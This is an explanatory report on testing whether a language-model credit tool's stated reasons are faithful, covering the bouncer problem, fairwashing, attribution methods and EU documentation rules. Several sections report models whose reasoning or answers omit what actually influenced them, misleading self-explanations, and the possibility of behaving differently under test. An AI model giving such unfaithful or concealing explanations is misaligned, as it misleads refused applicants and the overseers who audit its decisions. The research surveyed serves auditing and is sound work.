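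The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but it does not intend to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. NCLC (2025) explains how to keep using them in litigation. The withdrawal does not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so a lender must still give an applicant specific reasons.

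### The bouncer problem

EU and US law both require the real reasons, but applicants have little means of checking the reasons they receive. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Because this is illegal, he gives them a false reason they are likely to accept, such as their white shoes.

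To make this precise, divide an applicant's data into a legitimate part *l*, such as income, and a forbidden part *d*, such as ethnicity. (The forbidden part can also include anything else the service wants to hide, such as a trade secret.) A classifier C returns "approve" or "decline". It is legitimate if the forbidden part never makes a difference:

C(l, d) = C(l, d′) for all l, d and d′

Le Merrer and Trédan assume that an explanation works as a rule, so everyone to whom the stated reason applies gets the same decision. The applicant can check that the reason is true of her and that it fits the decision she received. She can't check whether the rule holds for other people. A dishonest service can exploit this in three steps:

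1. Compute the real decision, y = C(l, d), using the forbidden data.
2. Build a second classifier, C′, that ignores the forbidden data but gives this applicant the same decision, so that C′(l) = y.
3. Explain C′, and send that explanation with the decision.

Explaining one model with a simpler one is normal practice. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to a complex model's answers on variations of one input and uses the simple model as the explanation. The dishonest service does much the same, but chooses the simple model to hide something.

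Suppose a bank's rules approve everyone under 60, but approve older applicants only if they have no other loan. A 62-year-old with another loan is refused. The bank removes the age condition from the rule that applied to her, which leaves "decline anyone with another loan". This rule fits her file and her result without mentioning age.

A suitable C′ always exists. For example, it could give the decision y to anyone with exactly this applicant's legitimate data and the opposite decision to everyone else. That would be an odd rule to explain, but half of all legitimate classifiers would work. Each has an opposite that swaps all its approvals and refusals, and exactly one classifier in each pair gives this applicant y.

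No single explanation can expose the deception, because an honest service that really used C′ would send the applicant the same decision with the same explanation.

### Incoherent pairs

To expose the bank, the 62-year-old needs to compare herself with someone else. If a 49-year-old with the same income, debts and other legitimate data is approved, the two applicants form an incoherent pair:

l₁ = l₂, but C(l₁, d₁) ≠ C(l₂, d₂)

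By definition, a legitimate classifier never produces an incoherent pair, and any other classifier produces at least one. Testing every possible input would therefore show whether a classifier is legitimate. In realistic cases there are too many inputs to test them all, so a long search that finds nothing shows only that incoherent pairs are probably rare.

Sometimes a looser comparison is enough. If the bank says it declines anyone with another loan, any approved applicant with another loan disproves that, whatever else is in that person's file. But banks rarely give such absolute reasons. A bank that tells one applicant "Your debts are high for your income" can approve another whose debts are higher without contradicting itself, because that person may have had other strengths.

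In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed a check similar to a search for pairs. The firm would have had to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's own score, so that the customer could check its explanation. The CJEU did not give her an automatic right to such a list. If the information includes other people's personal data, the firm must give it to an authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority may therefore be able to make comparisons that an applicant cannot.

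### How many pairs it takes

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how easy it is to find incoherent pairs in the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each one a good or bad risk. They trained 30 small neural networks on the data and treated employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features. They then took 50 customers who were not in the training data, replaced each one's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the predicted label changed.

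The chance of finding at least one incoherent pair among n random pairs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of pairs that are incoherent. The table compares the number of pairs needed for a 99% chance under this formula with the numbers in the paper.

| Features changed | Labels that changed | Pairs needed for 99%, by the formula | Pairs needed for 99%, according to Le Merrer and Trédan |
|---|---|---|---|
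| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 490 |
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 368 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

All five of the paper's numbers match what the formula gives for a 99.9% chance, so Le Merrer and Trédan probably used 0.001 where they meant 0.01. They also seem to have swapped the numbers for employment and age, since the rarer change should need more pairs.

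Both sets of numbers use the average over the 30 networks, but the networks varied a lot. For all four features together, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points. A network one standard deviation below the average would change only 1.12% of labels, and it would take 409 attempts to have a 99% chance of finding a pair.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that the attack is arguably impractical for an isolated user to detect. That seems right for a loan applicant, who can't submit 107 pairs of applications. But the credit tool's developer could run 107 pairs for about $17, or 1,704 pairs for about $270, at the earlier estimate of $0.08 per call.

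Severe discrimination is also easier to find than mild discrimination. Suppose the tool approves a share q of files when they describe members of a favoured group, and a smaller share αq when the same files describe members of a disfavoured group. If it never approves the disfavoured version of a file while rejecting the favoured one, a share q(1 − α) of the pairs is incoherent. A common US rule of thumb treats an α below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. With α at 0.8 and q at 0.5, 10% of pairs are incoherent, and testing 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one.

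### Fairwashing

A service that invents a new C′ for every applicant risks being caught in a contradiction if applicants compare their explanations. It could instead look for a single false explanation that fits nearly everyone. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that this search can be automated. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values.

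Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the real model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often the rules give them a particular outcome. A higher β produces rules that look fairer but usually match the real model less closely.

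On US census data, the real model's predictions of who earned more than $50,000 a year showed a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best list of rules reduced the apparent gap to 5.8 points and agreed with the model for 90.8% of people. On criminal records from Florida, the apparent racial gap fell from 17 points to 8, but the rules agreed with the model for only 74.8% of people.

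LaundryML did better when it explained one decision at a time. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women and 285 Black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions. At the highest β, the program found rules that agreed with the real decision in every case. The rules showed no gap between the sexes among people similar to each woman, but for the defendants they still showed a gap of up to half the real one.

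A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested four datasets and several kinds of model. It found explanations that were less than half as unfair as the real models and still agreed with them for more than 81% to 96% of people, depending on the dataset. Agreement was above 90% for a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, but this is less impressive because the real models' gap in outcomes between men and women was only two or three percentage points.

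The false explanations worked almost as well for people outside the data used to build them, and often for other models trained on the same task. High agreement between an explanation and a model's decisions is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is honest. It is also weak evidence that the model is unchanged, since an explanation written before an unannounced update might still fit most decisions afterwards.

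Even so, the bank would have trouble if it used the same rules to explain all its decisions, because one applicant in ten would receive rules that pointed to the opposite of the model's decision.

### How far the comparison fits the credit tool

The credit tool's developer is much better placed than someone outside a nightclub, because it can choose exactly how two files differ and send them as often as it likes. Le Merrer and Trédan note that a service could block people who send too many queries, and that users of a social network may not know what data it holds about them. The developer is a paying customer, and because it prepares the files itself, it knows what the model receives about each applicant, apart from anything the host adds.

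The model provider has little reason to lie about one bank's loans, but the bank and the developer have more to hide, because they choose the lending rules, write the instruction and may be liable if a forbidden ground affects a decision. To the applicant, they are the bouncer, who can hide the real reason for a refusal. If they show her only the model's reasons, she cannot verify them, even if everyone is honest. Paired tests would give her better evidence, especially if an authority or independent auditor could repeat them.

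Incoherent pairs are harder to interpret with a language model because its answers vary randomly. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the same input always gets the same decision, but in Suzuki's tests, identical runs on GPT-6 Astra disagreed slightly more often than labels changed in the German Credit experiment, even when all four features were swapped. The developer therefore can't draw a conclusion about the credit tool from one incoherent pair and has to compare approval rates over several runs of each version.

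The forbidden data is also harder to separate from the rest in a loan file than in a table like the German Credit dataset, where age and sex have their own columns. A name, a school or a phrase in the notes may suggest the applicant's ethnicity, and changing only the stated nationality leaves those clues in place. The definition of a legitimate classifier has a similar weakness. If postcode counts as legitimate data, a tool that penalises certain postcodes passes the test, even if this has much the same effect as penalising an ethnic group.

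### When nobody is lying

For the credit tool, a model whose stated reasons have little to do with its decision is a more likely problem than a provider that lies. The model generates both the decision and the reasons as text, and nothing in this process guarantees that the reasons describe what produced the decision.

The proof about single explanations still holds, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. It requires only that two different models, one of which used forbidden data, could have produced the same decision and reasons. A developer therefore cannot establish from a single self-explanation that it is faithful. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They treat fairwashing as a risk built into every method that constructs explanations after the fact, and argue that these methods can never certify that a model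 reasons in the same way about different groups.

They argue in part that observational data cannot reveal a model's reasoning without assumptions about cause and effect. The developer, however, can also change the inputs. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get approved, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. The developer could detect this by raising the debts in both files step by step and recording when each approval turns into a refusal. If the refusals began at different debt levels, that would be strong evidence that the model treats the two applicants differently, though it would not reveal the computation behind the difference.

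Testing is more informative when there is no deception, because a dishonest service could behave well on test files and cheat on others. If a model's explanations are unreliable but not deceptive, its failures on a random sample should be a fair guide to its failures on similar files, provided it doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. The statistical limits on flip rates, including the rule of three, then also apply to the rate of wrong explanations.

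In another respect, an honest mistake is harder to deal with than a lie. Dun & Bradstreet had a scoring procedure, and a court could order the firm to explain it. But when a language model refuses an applicant, nobody at the bank, the developer or the model provider may know the true reasons, and a cryptographic proof that particular weights produced the answer would not reveal them. Someone has to work them out by experiment, and the developer is usually best placed to do so.

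The developer can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving less of the decision to the model. The model could extract income, debts and missed payments from the file, and ordinary code could then apply the bank's rules. The rule the applicant failed would be the real reason for the refusal, and she could check the extracted figures against her own records. Schnurr notes that models simple enough to interpret are often less accurate, and fixed rules would miss anything useful in the free-text notes. The bank could limit this loss by using fixed rules only for refusals and letting the model choose between "approve" and "refer" for everyone else.

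## Testing by queries whether an explanation is faithful

A developer with only API access can look for the reasons behind a credit decision by changing the applicant's file and seeing how the decision changes, asking the model for its reasons, or reading whatever part of the model's reasoning the API returns. Changing the file costs the most, but it directly measures influence on the decision, so the developer can also use it to check the other two methods.

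### Attribution by changing the file

Attribution methods give each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest one, leave-one-out, removes a single entry from the file and records the difference:

contribution of entry i = v(X) − v(X without i)

Here X is the complete file, and v is the share of runs in which the tool gives a particular decision, such as "decline". Leave-one-out fails when either of two entries would be enough to produce the decision. Suppose an applicant has high debts and recent defaults, and the tool would refuse her for either. Removing one entry changes nothing because the other is still there, so leave-one-out gives both a contribution of zero, even though they led to the refusal.

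Shapley values avoid this. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. An entry's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every combination of the other entries:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of entries without i

In this formula, n is the number of entries in the file and |S| is the number of entries in S. In the example, adding the debts to an otherwise clean file raises the refusal rate by 100 percentage points, but adding them to a file with defaults doesn't change it. The debts get the average, 50 points, and so do the defaults.

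This method is expensive because n entries form 2ⁿ combinations. A file with 12 entries has 4,096 combinations, so running each five times takes 20,480 calls. At the earlier estimate of $0.08 per call, explaining one decision would cost about $1,640, and each additional entry would double that. The table compares some cheaper methods.

| Method, for a file with 12 entries | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
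| Leave-one-out, five runs per version | 65 | $5 |
| Shapley values within sliding windows of three entries, five runs per version | 220 | $18 |
| Shapley values from four random orders, with five typical applicants as background | 260 | $21 |
| Exact Shapley values, five runs per version | 20,480 | $1,638 |

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes the sliding window, a method that varies three neighbouring entries at a time and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. The paper proves that this method can give different values to two entries with equal effects because of their positions in the file. It also shows that random variation in a language model's answers stops exact Shapley values from adding up to the total effect, unless the tester stores one result per combination of entries and reuses it. However, storing results makes the tool look more consistent than it is.

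In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), AlMarri, Marti and colleagues used the random orders on loan records with 21 entries, adding the entries one at a time and filling in those not yet added with values from five typical borrowers. This took about 440 calls per borrower, compared with about 2,205 for KernelSHAP, another common estimator. KernelSHAP can also work from a small sample of the combinations. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), 200 combinations of 100 adjectives were enough to detect the strongest effects, but testing each one on 285 questions still took 57,000 calls per model.

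LIME, mentioned in the previous section, also switches entries on and off at random. As *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) explains, it turns each version of the input into a row of ones and zeros and fits a simple model to those rows and the answers. In the usual linear form, this is

g(z) = w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is 1 if entry j is present, and the weight wⱼ is that entry's contribution. The developer chooses how many versions to run, and therefore the price. A linear model misses combinations, however, such as debts that matter only when income is low.

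Random variation affects the cheap methods most. With five runs per version, each leave-one-out result on a close decision has a standard error of up to 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for exact Shapley values, which average over thousands of versions. For the credit tool, a reasonable compromise is to group the entries into income, debts, repayment history and notes. These four groups form 16 combinations, and running each combination 20 times would cost about $26.

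All these methods test the model on unrealistic applications. A model may refuse an application without an income because the income is missing, so the refusal is little evidence of how it treats a low one. Filling the gap with a typical applicant's salary can produce contradictions, such as high pay alongside two years of unemployment. Developers should therefore use attributions to choose which realistic changes to test next.

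### What the model writes about its own decision

A self-explanation takes only a few extra tokens. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the decision. An explanation that names the applicant's debts but omits their postcode would fail this demanding standard if both affected the decision.

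The paper adds that a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, is faithful only if the conclusion depends on the reasoning. Researchers test this by cutting a trace short or planting an error in it and checking whether the answer changes. The credit tool's developer cannot do this, because the leading model providers return at most a summary of the trace. If the summary omits a factor, the developer cannot tell whether the original trace omitted it too.

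AlMarri and colleagues asked three small open models whether a given feature would help or hurt a loan application, then compared each answer with estimated Shapley values for the feature's effect on that model's predictions. The two often agreed, but Gemma-2-9B wrote that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against an applicant, while its predictions of repayment rose at high ratios. This mismatch is fairly weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the question was about loans in general and the Shapley estimates came from only four random orderings of the features.

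### Comparing influence with mention

The counterfactual test of faithfulness works on individual decisions. The developer inserts or changes one element of a file and records two things: whether the decision changes (influence) and whether the new reasons mention the element (mention). Suppose the developer does this with 200 files and gets these results:

| | Reasons mention the element | Reasons do not mention it |
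|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | 30 | 20 |
| Decision stays the same | 10 | 140 |

Many studies report only the top row, where the reasons mention 30 of 50 influential elements, or 60%. A model could score 100% on this measure by listing everything in the file. The correlation between influence and mention uses all four cells:

φ = (30 × 140 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 150 × 40 × 160) ≈ 0.58

A correlation of 1 would mean that the reasons mention an element exactly when it changes the decision. If the reasons mentioned 60% of the elements regardless of their influence, the correlation would be 0.

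Random variation between runs lowers the correlation. If two identical runs disagree 4.6% of the time, as Suzuki found for GPT-6 Astra, about 9 of the 50 changed decisions may not have been caused by the inserted element, and a faithful explanation would not mention the element in those cases. Moving 9 cases from "changes" to "stays the same" in the right-hand column raises the correlation to about 0.68. The developer should therefore run both versions of each file several times and count an element as influential only if it changes the usual decision.

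The test also depends on which elements the developer thinks of inserting. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a broader search for influences that the reasoning never mentions, which included a test on 2,500 invented loan applications. It compares versions of each application that differ in one concept, discards concepts that the model's reasoning mentions, and applies McNemar's test to the rest. The test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If b applicants lose their approval and c gain one, the statistic is

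(b − c)² / (b + c)

With 40 losses and 15 gains, the test statistic is about 11.4. A value this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The method suits a model whose answers vary, because random flips go about equally in both directions and mostly cancel out.

### Reasoning that omits what influenced the answer

In most experiments on reasoning traces, researchers plant a hint in an exam question, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

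In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Reasoning traces are therefore much more complete for some models than for others, and a developer can't apply one model's rate to another. The rates also depend on who or what judges the traces, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

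An API customer usually sees only the final answer, which reveals less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the traces and the answers for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned it in 819 answers. The 55.4% may be too high as a measure of what the answers leave out, because the search terms included everyday words such as "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand words. The credit tool also asks for reasons in every call, so its answers may mention more of what influenced them.

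Whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint also depends on how the hint is worded and where it appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 open models with explicit and implied preferences, which came from either the user or a tool the model had called. Every model's reasoning was less likely to acknowledge an implied preference than an explicit one, and less likely to acknowledge one from a tool than one from the user. This is a problem for lenders, because a school or postcode that suggests an applicant's ethnicity is an implied cue, and the model may find it in a retrieved document.

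Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a prompt for a historical timeline that presented Woodrow Wilson as the opposite of neutral. The model relied instead on its background knowledge of the real Wilson. In 27 of 30 traces, its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him, and in the other three it stated as fact that he was neutral. The credit tool could fail in a similar way if the bank had a rule to disregard old bankruptcies. The model could count an old bankruptcy anyway, based on general knowledge of how lenders behave, and write reasons that mention neither the bankruptcy nor the rule.

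The same study found that tools for reading the model's internals revealed nothing beyond what was evident from the transcript alone. So white-box access might not have solved the developer's problem, at least with the tools and model in that experiment.

### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Tests with planted hints become less informative as models learn to ignore the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

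In their experiment, one model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question, and predicts how the first model will answer the similar one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

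NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven datasets contained records about people, such as patients, employees or bank customers, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most two features and came from real data where possible, which avoids most of the strange inputs that attribution methods create. Five other models served as predictors.

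Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when the alternative was to swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

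On the income data, the misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in race, sex or age. The explanations therefore did not mainly conceal prejudice, and a developer who tests only for protected characteristics could miss many of the wrong explanations that applicants receive.

To test whether models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. This supports their claim that models have some such knowledge, but it also means that another model given only the question and the answer can supply most of the predictive value. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes what happened inside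 the model.

The credit tool's developer could run this test on its own files. Testing 500 files, each paired with a slightly different one, would take 1,000 calls to the tool, which would cost about $80, plus the predictors' calls. But the result would be an average, and a refused applicant needs to know whether the explanation in her own case is faithful.

### Asking the model what would have changed the decision

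An applicant may find it most useful to learn what would have got her approved. The Court of Justice accepted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this kind of information could be enough. Getting it directly from the model would be convenient, if the model could supply it.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can identify changes to an input that would alter their own answers. They built three small datasets on income, house prices and heart disease, each containing every possible combination of values for two to four features. They asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, to classify every combination, and so learned exactly which changes would alter each answer. Then they asked each model to revise an input so that its answer would change, and had the same model classify the revised version in a new conversation.

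The revisions nearly always worked, but they were far larger than necessary. When the task was to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of revisions were the smallest that would have worked. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, that share rose to 14.9%, but many revisions were now too small to work. On the income data, the share of revisions that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%.

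For one model, the researchers reworded the classification prompt 50 times, and 91.4% of the failed revisions failed under every wording, so unstable answers do not explain the failures. In a loan decision, a model making the first kind of error would tell an applicant to clear all her debts when paying off a tenth would be enough. A model making the second would tell her to pay off a tenth, then refuse her again after she did.

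Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more hopeful result on text. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change the model's own classification. Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. The trend cannot continue for long, because the share cannot exceed 100%, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit of size among commercial models in their prediction test. Film reviews are also an easy case, since replacing "terrible" with "great" is usually enough to change the classification.

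Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but they worked less often. A developer who revises the credit tool's prompt until its reasons sound sensible to a loan officer could similarly make those reasons less faithful.

Finding the change by experiment is safer. A developer considering 16 possible reductions in an applicant's monthly debt payments can find the smallest one that works by repeatedly halving the range, provided that a larger reduction never hurts the applicant's chances. This takes four tests. At five runs per test, that is 20 calls, which cost about $1.60. The developer can use a model's suggestion as a starting point.

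### Training models to name their influences

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the counterfactual test into a training method. They inserted a random word or a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion, into questions for two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not.

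The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.40–0.54 for random words and 0.61–0.66 for hints. It reached 0.69 on a type of question absent from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels taught the models to detect which insertions had changed their answers, but their explanations still did not mention those insertions.

The researchers labelled which insertions were influential before training and did not update the labels as the models changed, so part of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. The paper also gives identical figures for hints, 0.664 and 0.607, in two different experiments, which looks like a copying error. A model trained on one kind of insertion mostly failed on the other, so the skill was narrow.

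A customer who can only send prompts cannot train a model this way, but a model provider could. A developer choosing between providers could ask each one for the correlation on tasks like the developer's own.

### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the existing tests are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. The tests grew up around simpler models, and they rest on assumptions that language models violate:

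- Identical inputs should give identical outputs, but a language model's decisions and reasons both vary between runs.
- Similar inputs should lead to similar decisions for similar reasons, but a missing comma can change a language model's answer. Even the request for an explanation can change it.
- Each part of the input should contribute independently, so that removing it reveals its importance. But a model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, or react to the unnatural text that the removal creates.

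To control for the first two problems, the developer can repeat every run, compare the effect of a meaningful change with that of a trivial rewording, and always request reasons in the same way, as the credit tool does. Mayne and colleagues also measured how much random variation limited their scores. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have reached a gain of 78%, while the explanations gave 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

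The third problem is serious for leave-one-out and LIME but matters less for tests that replace one realistic file with another, because these involve no claim about independent contributions. If such a test shows that a model ignores the entry its reasons cite, the explanation is unfaithful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. They exclude prediction tests from their discussion because, they say, these derive from the notions of faithfulness and plausibility, so their argument does not directly address the results of Mayne and colleagues.

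These replies don't fully answer the objection, because different internal processes can produce the same results, as in the bouncer problem. The developer can show that an explanation is wrong, or how often explanations of a certain kind are right about the tested changes, but not that a particular explanation describes the model's reasoning.

Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge self-explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, but they insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They suggest treating the model's reasons as arguments for a human to weigh. This works for a credit officer, who can check the arguments against the file before deciding. It helps a refused applicant much less, because the applicant is entitled to the reasons that actually led to the refusal.

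### Letting the model extract and a rule decide

The developer can avoid the question of whether an explanation is faithful for most of the decision by using the model only to extract facts, as the previous section suggested, and applying a simple rule to them. Two recent systems illustrate such rules.

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no questions about a borrower's credit record and answer them for each borrower. A logistic regression then combined the answers:

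ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ bⱼfⱼ

Here p is the probability that the borrower is a bad risk, fⱼ is 1 if the answer to question j is yes, and bⱼ is its weight. The model used the classifier's mistakes to revise the questions over several rounds. The question with the largest weight, 0.652, was whether the borrower had used more than 40% of the available revolving credit. Since e^0.652 is about 1.9, a yes nearly doubles the odds of a bad rating.

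This system classified 69.0% of borrowers correctly. The same model deciding directly, without the questions, got 50.7%, no better than chance, because it rated about 80% of borrowers as bad risks when only half were. But the system had an advantage, because its regression learned from 400 labelled examples and the model deciding directly had none. A basic classifier that only counted words reached 62.3% with the same labels, so the labels probably account for much of the difference.

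Still, the result suggests that an inspectable rule need not be less accurate on structured credit data. AlMarri and colleagues found something similar with LightGBM, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. It distinguished good loans from bad ones better than any of their three language models, scoring 0.73 against 0.67 for the best of them, where guessing would score 0.5. But hundreds of trees are much harder for an applicant to follow than ten questions.

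*Rule Forest* (2025), which predicts the success of start-up companies, uses an even simpler rule. A language model writes many yes-or-no questions, each yes adds one point, and the total is the score. Experts can add their own questions and see how each one affects the result. In the paper's experiment, this made the predictions more precise.

With either design, the bank can tell an applicant which answers counted against her, how much each weighed, and which change would have led to an approval, without running any queries. After a model update, the developer only has to recheck the extraction, because the rule has stayed the same.

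Extraction errors still matter. If the model answers each of ten questions correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 10% of files contain at least one wrong answer. The developer should measure the extraction error rate separately from the accuracy of the decisions, and can reduce it by having ordinary code read any figure already stored in a database field.

The design also does not show how the model answers questions that require judgement. Checking whether debts exceed a threshold takes only arithmetic, but the answer to whether an applicant has "stable employment" may depend on how the model interprets three short contracts, and it might interpret them less favourably if the applicant has a foreign name. The rule would then accurately show that the answer was "no stable employment", but not that the name influenced it. The rule also does not show why each question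 has its particular weight, which may reflect past prejudice in the bank's records.

The developer can look for such effects by changing the name and comparing the extracted answers. This is easier than testing the reasons for a whole decision, because a credit officer can read the contracts and determine the right answer.

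## What the model provider's documentation shows

The model provider knows things about its model that the credit tool's developer cannot learn from queries, and EU law requires it to share some of them in its documentation. Companies also publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model before releasing it. Both kinds of document can help the developer, although neither contains much about loan decisions.

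### What the Act and the Code require

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, a term that covers most foundation models, to document each model for companies that intend to build it into an AI system. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules cover models released since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 53 doesn't mention a contract, so the developer seems entitled to the documentation even if it buys the model through a cloud host.

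A model provider can show that it complies with Article 53 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list, so both must still show that they comply with Article 53 in some other way.

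Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as intended for downstream developers, national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories should give downstream developers their items proactively. National authorities receive their items only when the AI Office requests them, and only if the items are strictly necessary for the AI Office's work or the authorities' own.

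| Topic | What downstream developers receive | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, versions covered, release dates, any model it was built from | Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash or the web address of the service |
| Design | Type of architecture, approximate size, maximum length of inputs and outputs | Exact size, how the provider trained the model and why it chose that approach |
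| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable kinds of system, how to integrate the model | Little beyond this |
| Data | Type, broad sources, how the provider cleaned and processed it | Amount, languages, regions and subjects covered, measures to detect bias |
| Resources | Nothing | Computation, training time, energy |

The developer loses little by not receiving the evidence of authenticity, which for a model behind an API may be no more than a web address the developer already has. The missing details about the training data matter more, because a description of its languages and regions could suggest which applicants the model is likely to handle badly. The Form reserves that description for authorities, so a national authority investigating the credit tool could learn things about the model that the developer had never been told.

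A downstream developer can also ask for additional information, which signatories promise to supply if the developer needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Signatories have 14 days to respond, except in exceptional circumstances, and may protect their trade secrets. A specific question will probably work better than a request for "all robustness results". For example, the developer could ask whether the provider has tested how document order affects the model's decisions, which version it tested, and what it found.

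Signatories also keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. This could help if an applicant challenges an old decision.

### What Article 15 calls for

Article 15 requires the credit tool to be accurate, robust and secure. Schnurr lists seven kinds of information that a supplier may need to share to help meet these requirements. The table compares his list with the Form and with what the developer can find out for itself.

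| Information | Does the Form cover it? | Can the developer find out through queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | No | Yes, on its own files |
| How performance varies between inputs, over time and between settings | No | For the groups and periods it tests |
| What may trigger a deterioration | No | Only triggers it thinks of trying |
| How the supplier measured performance, and how widely it tested | In part: the type, sources and processing of test data, but no methods or results | No |
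| Possible errors, faults and inconsistencies | No | Those that its tests happen to reveal |
| Vulnerabilities and safeguards | No | Only weaknesses that its attacks expose |
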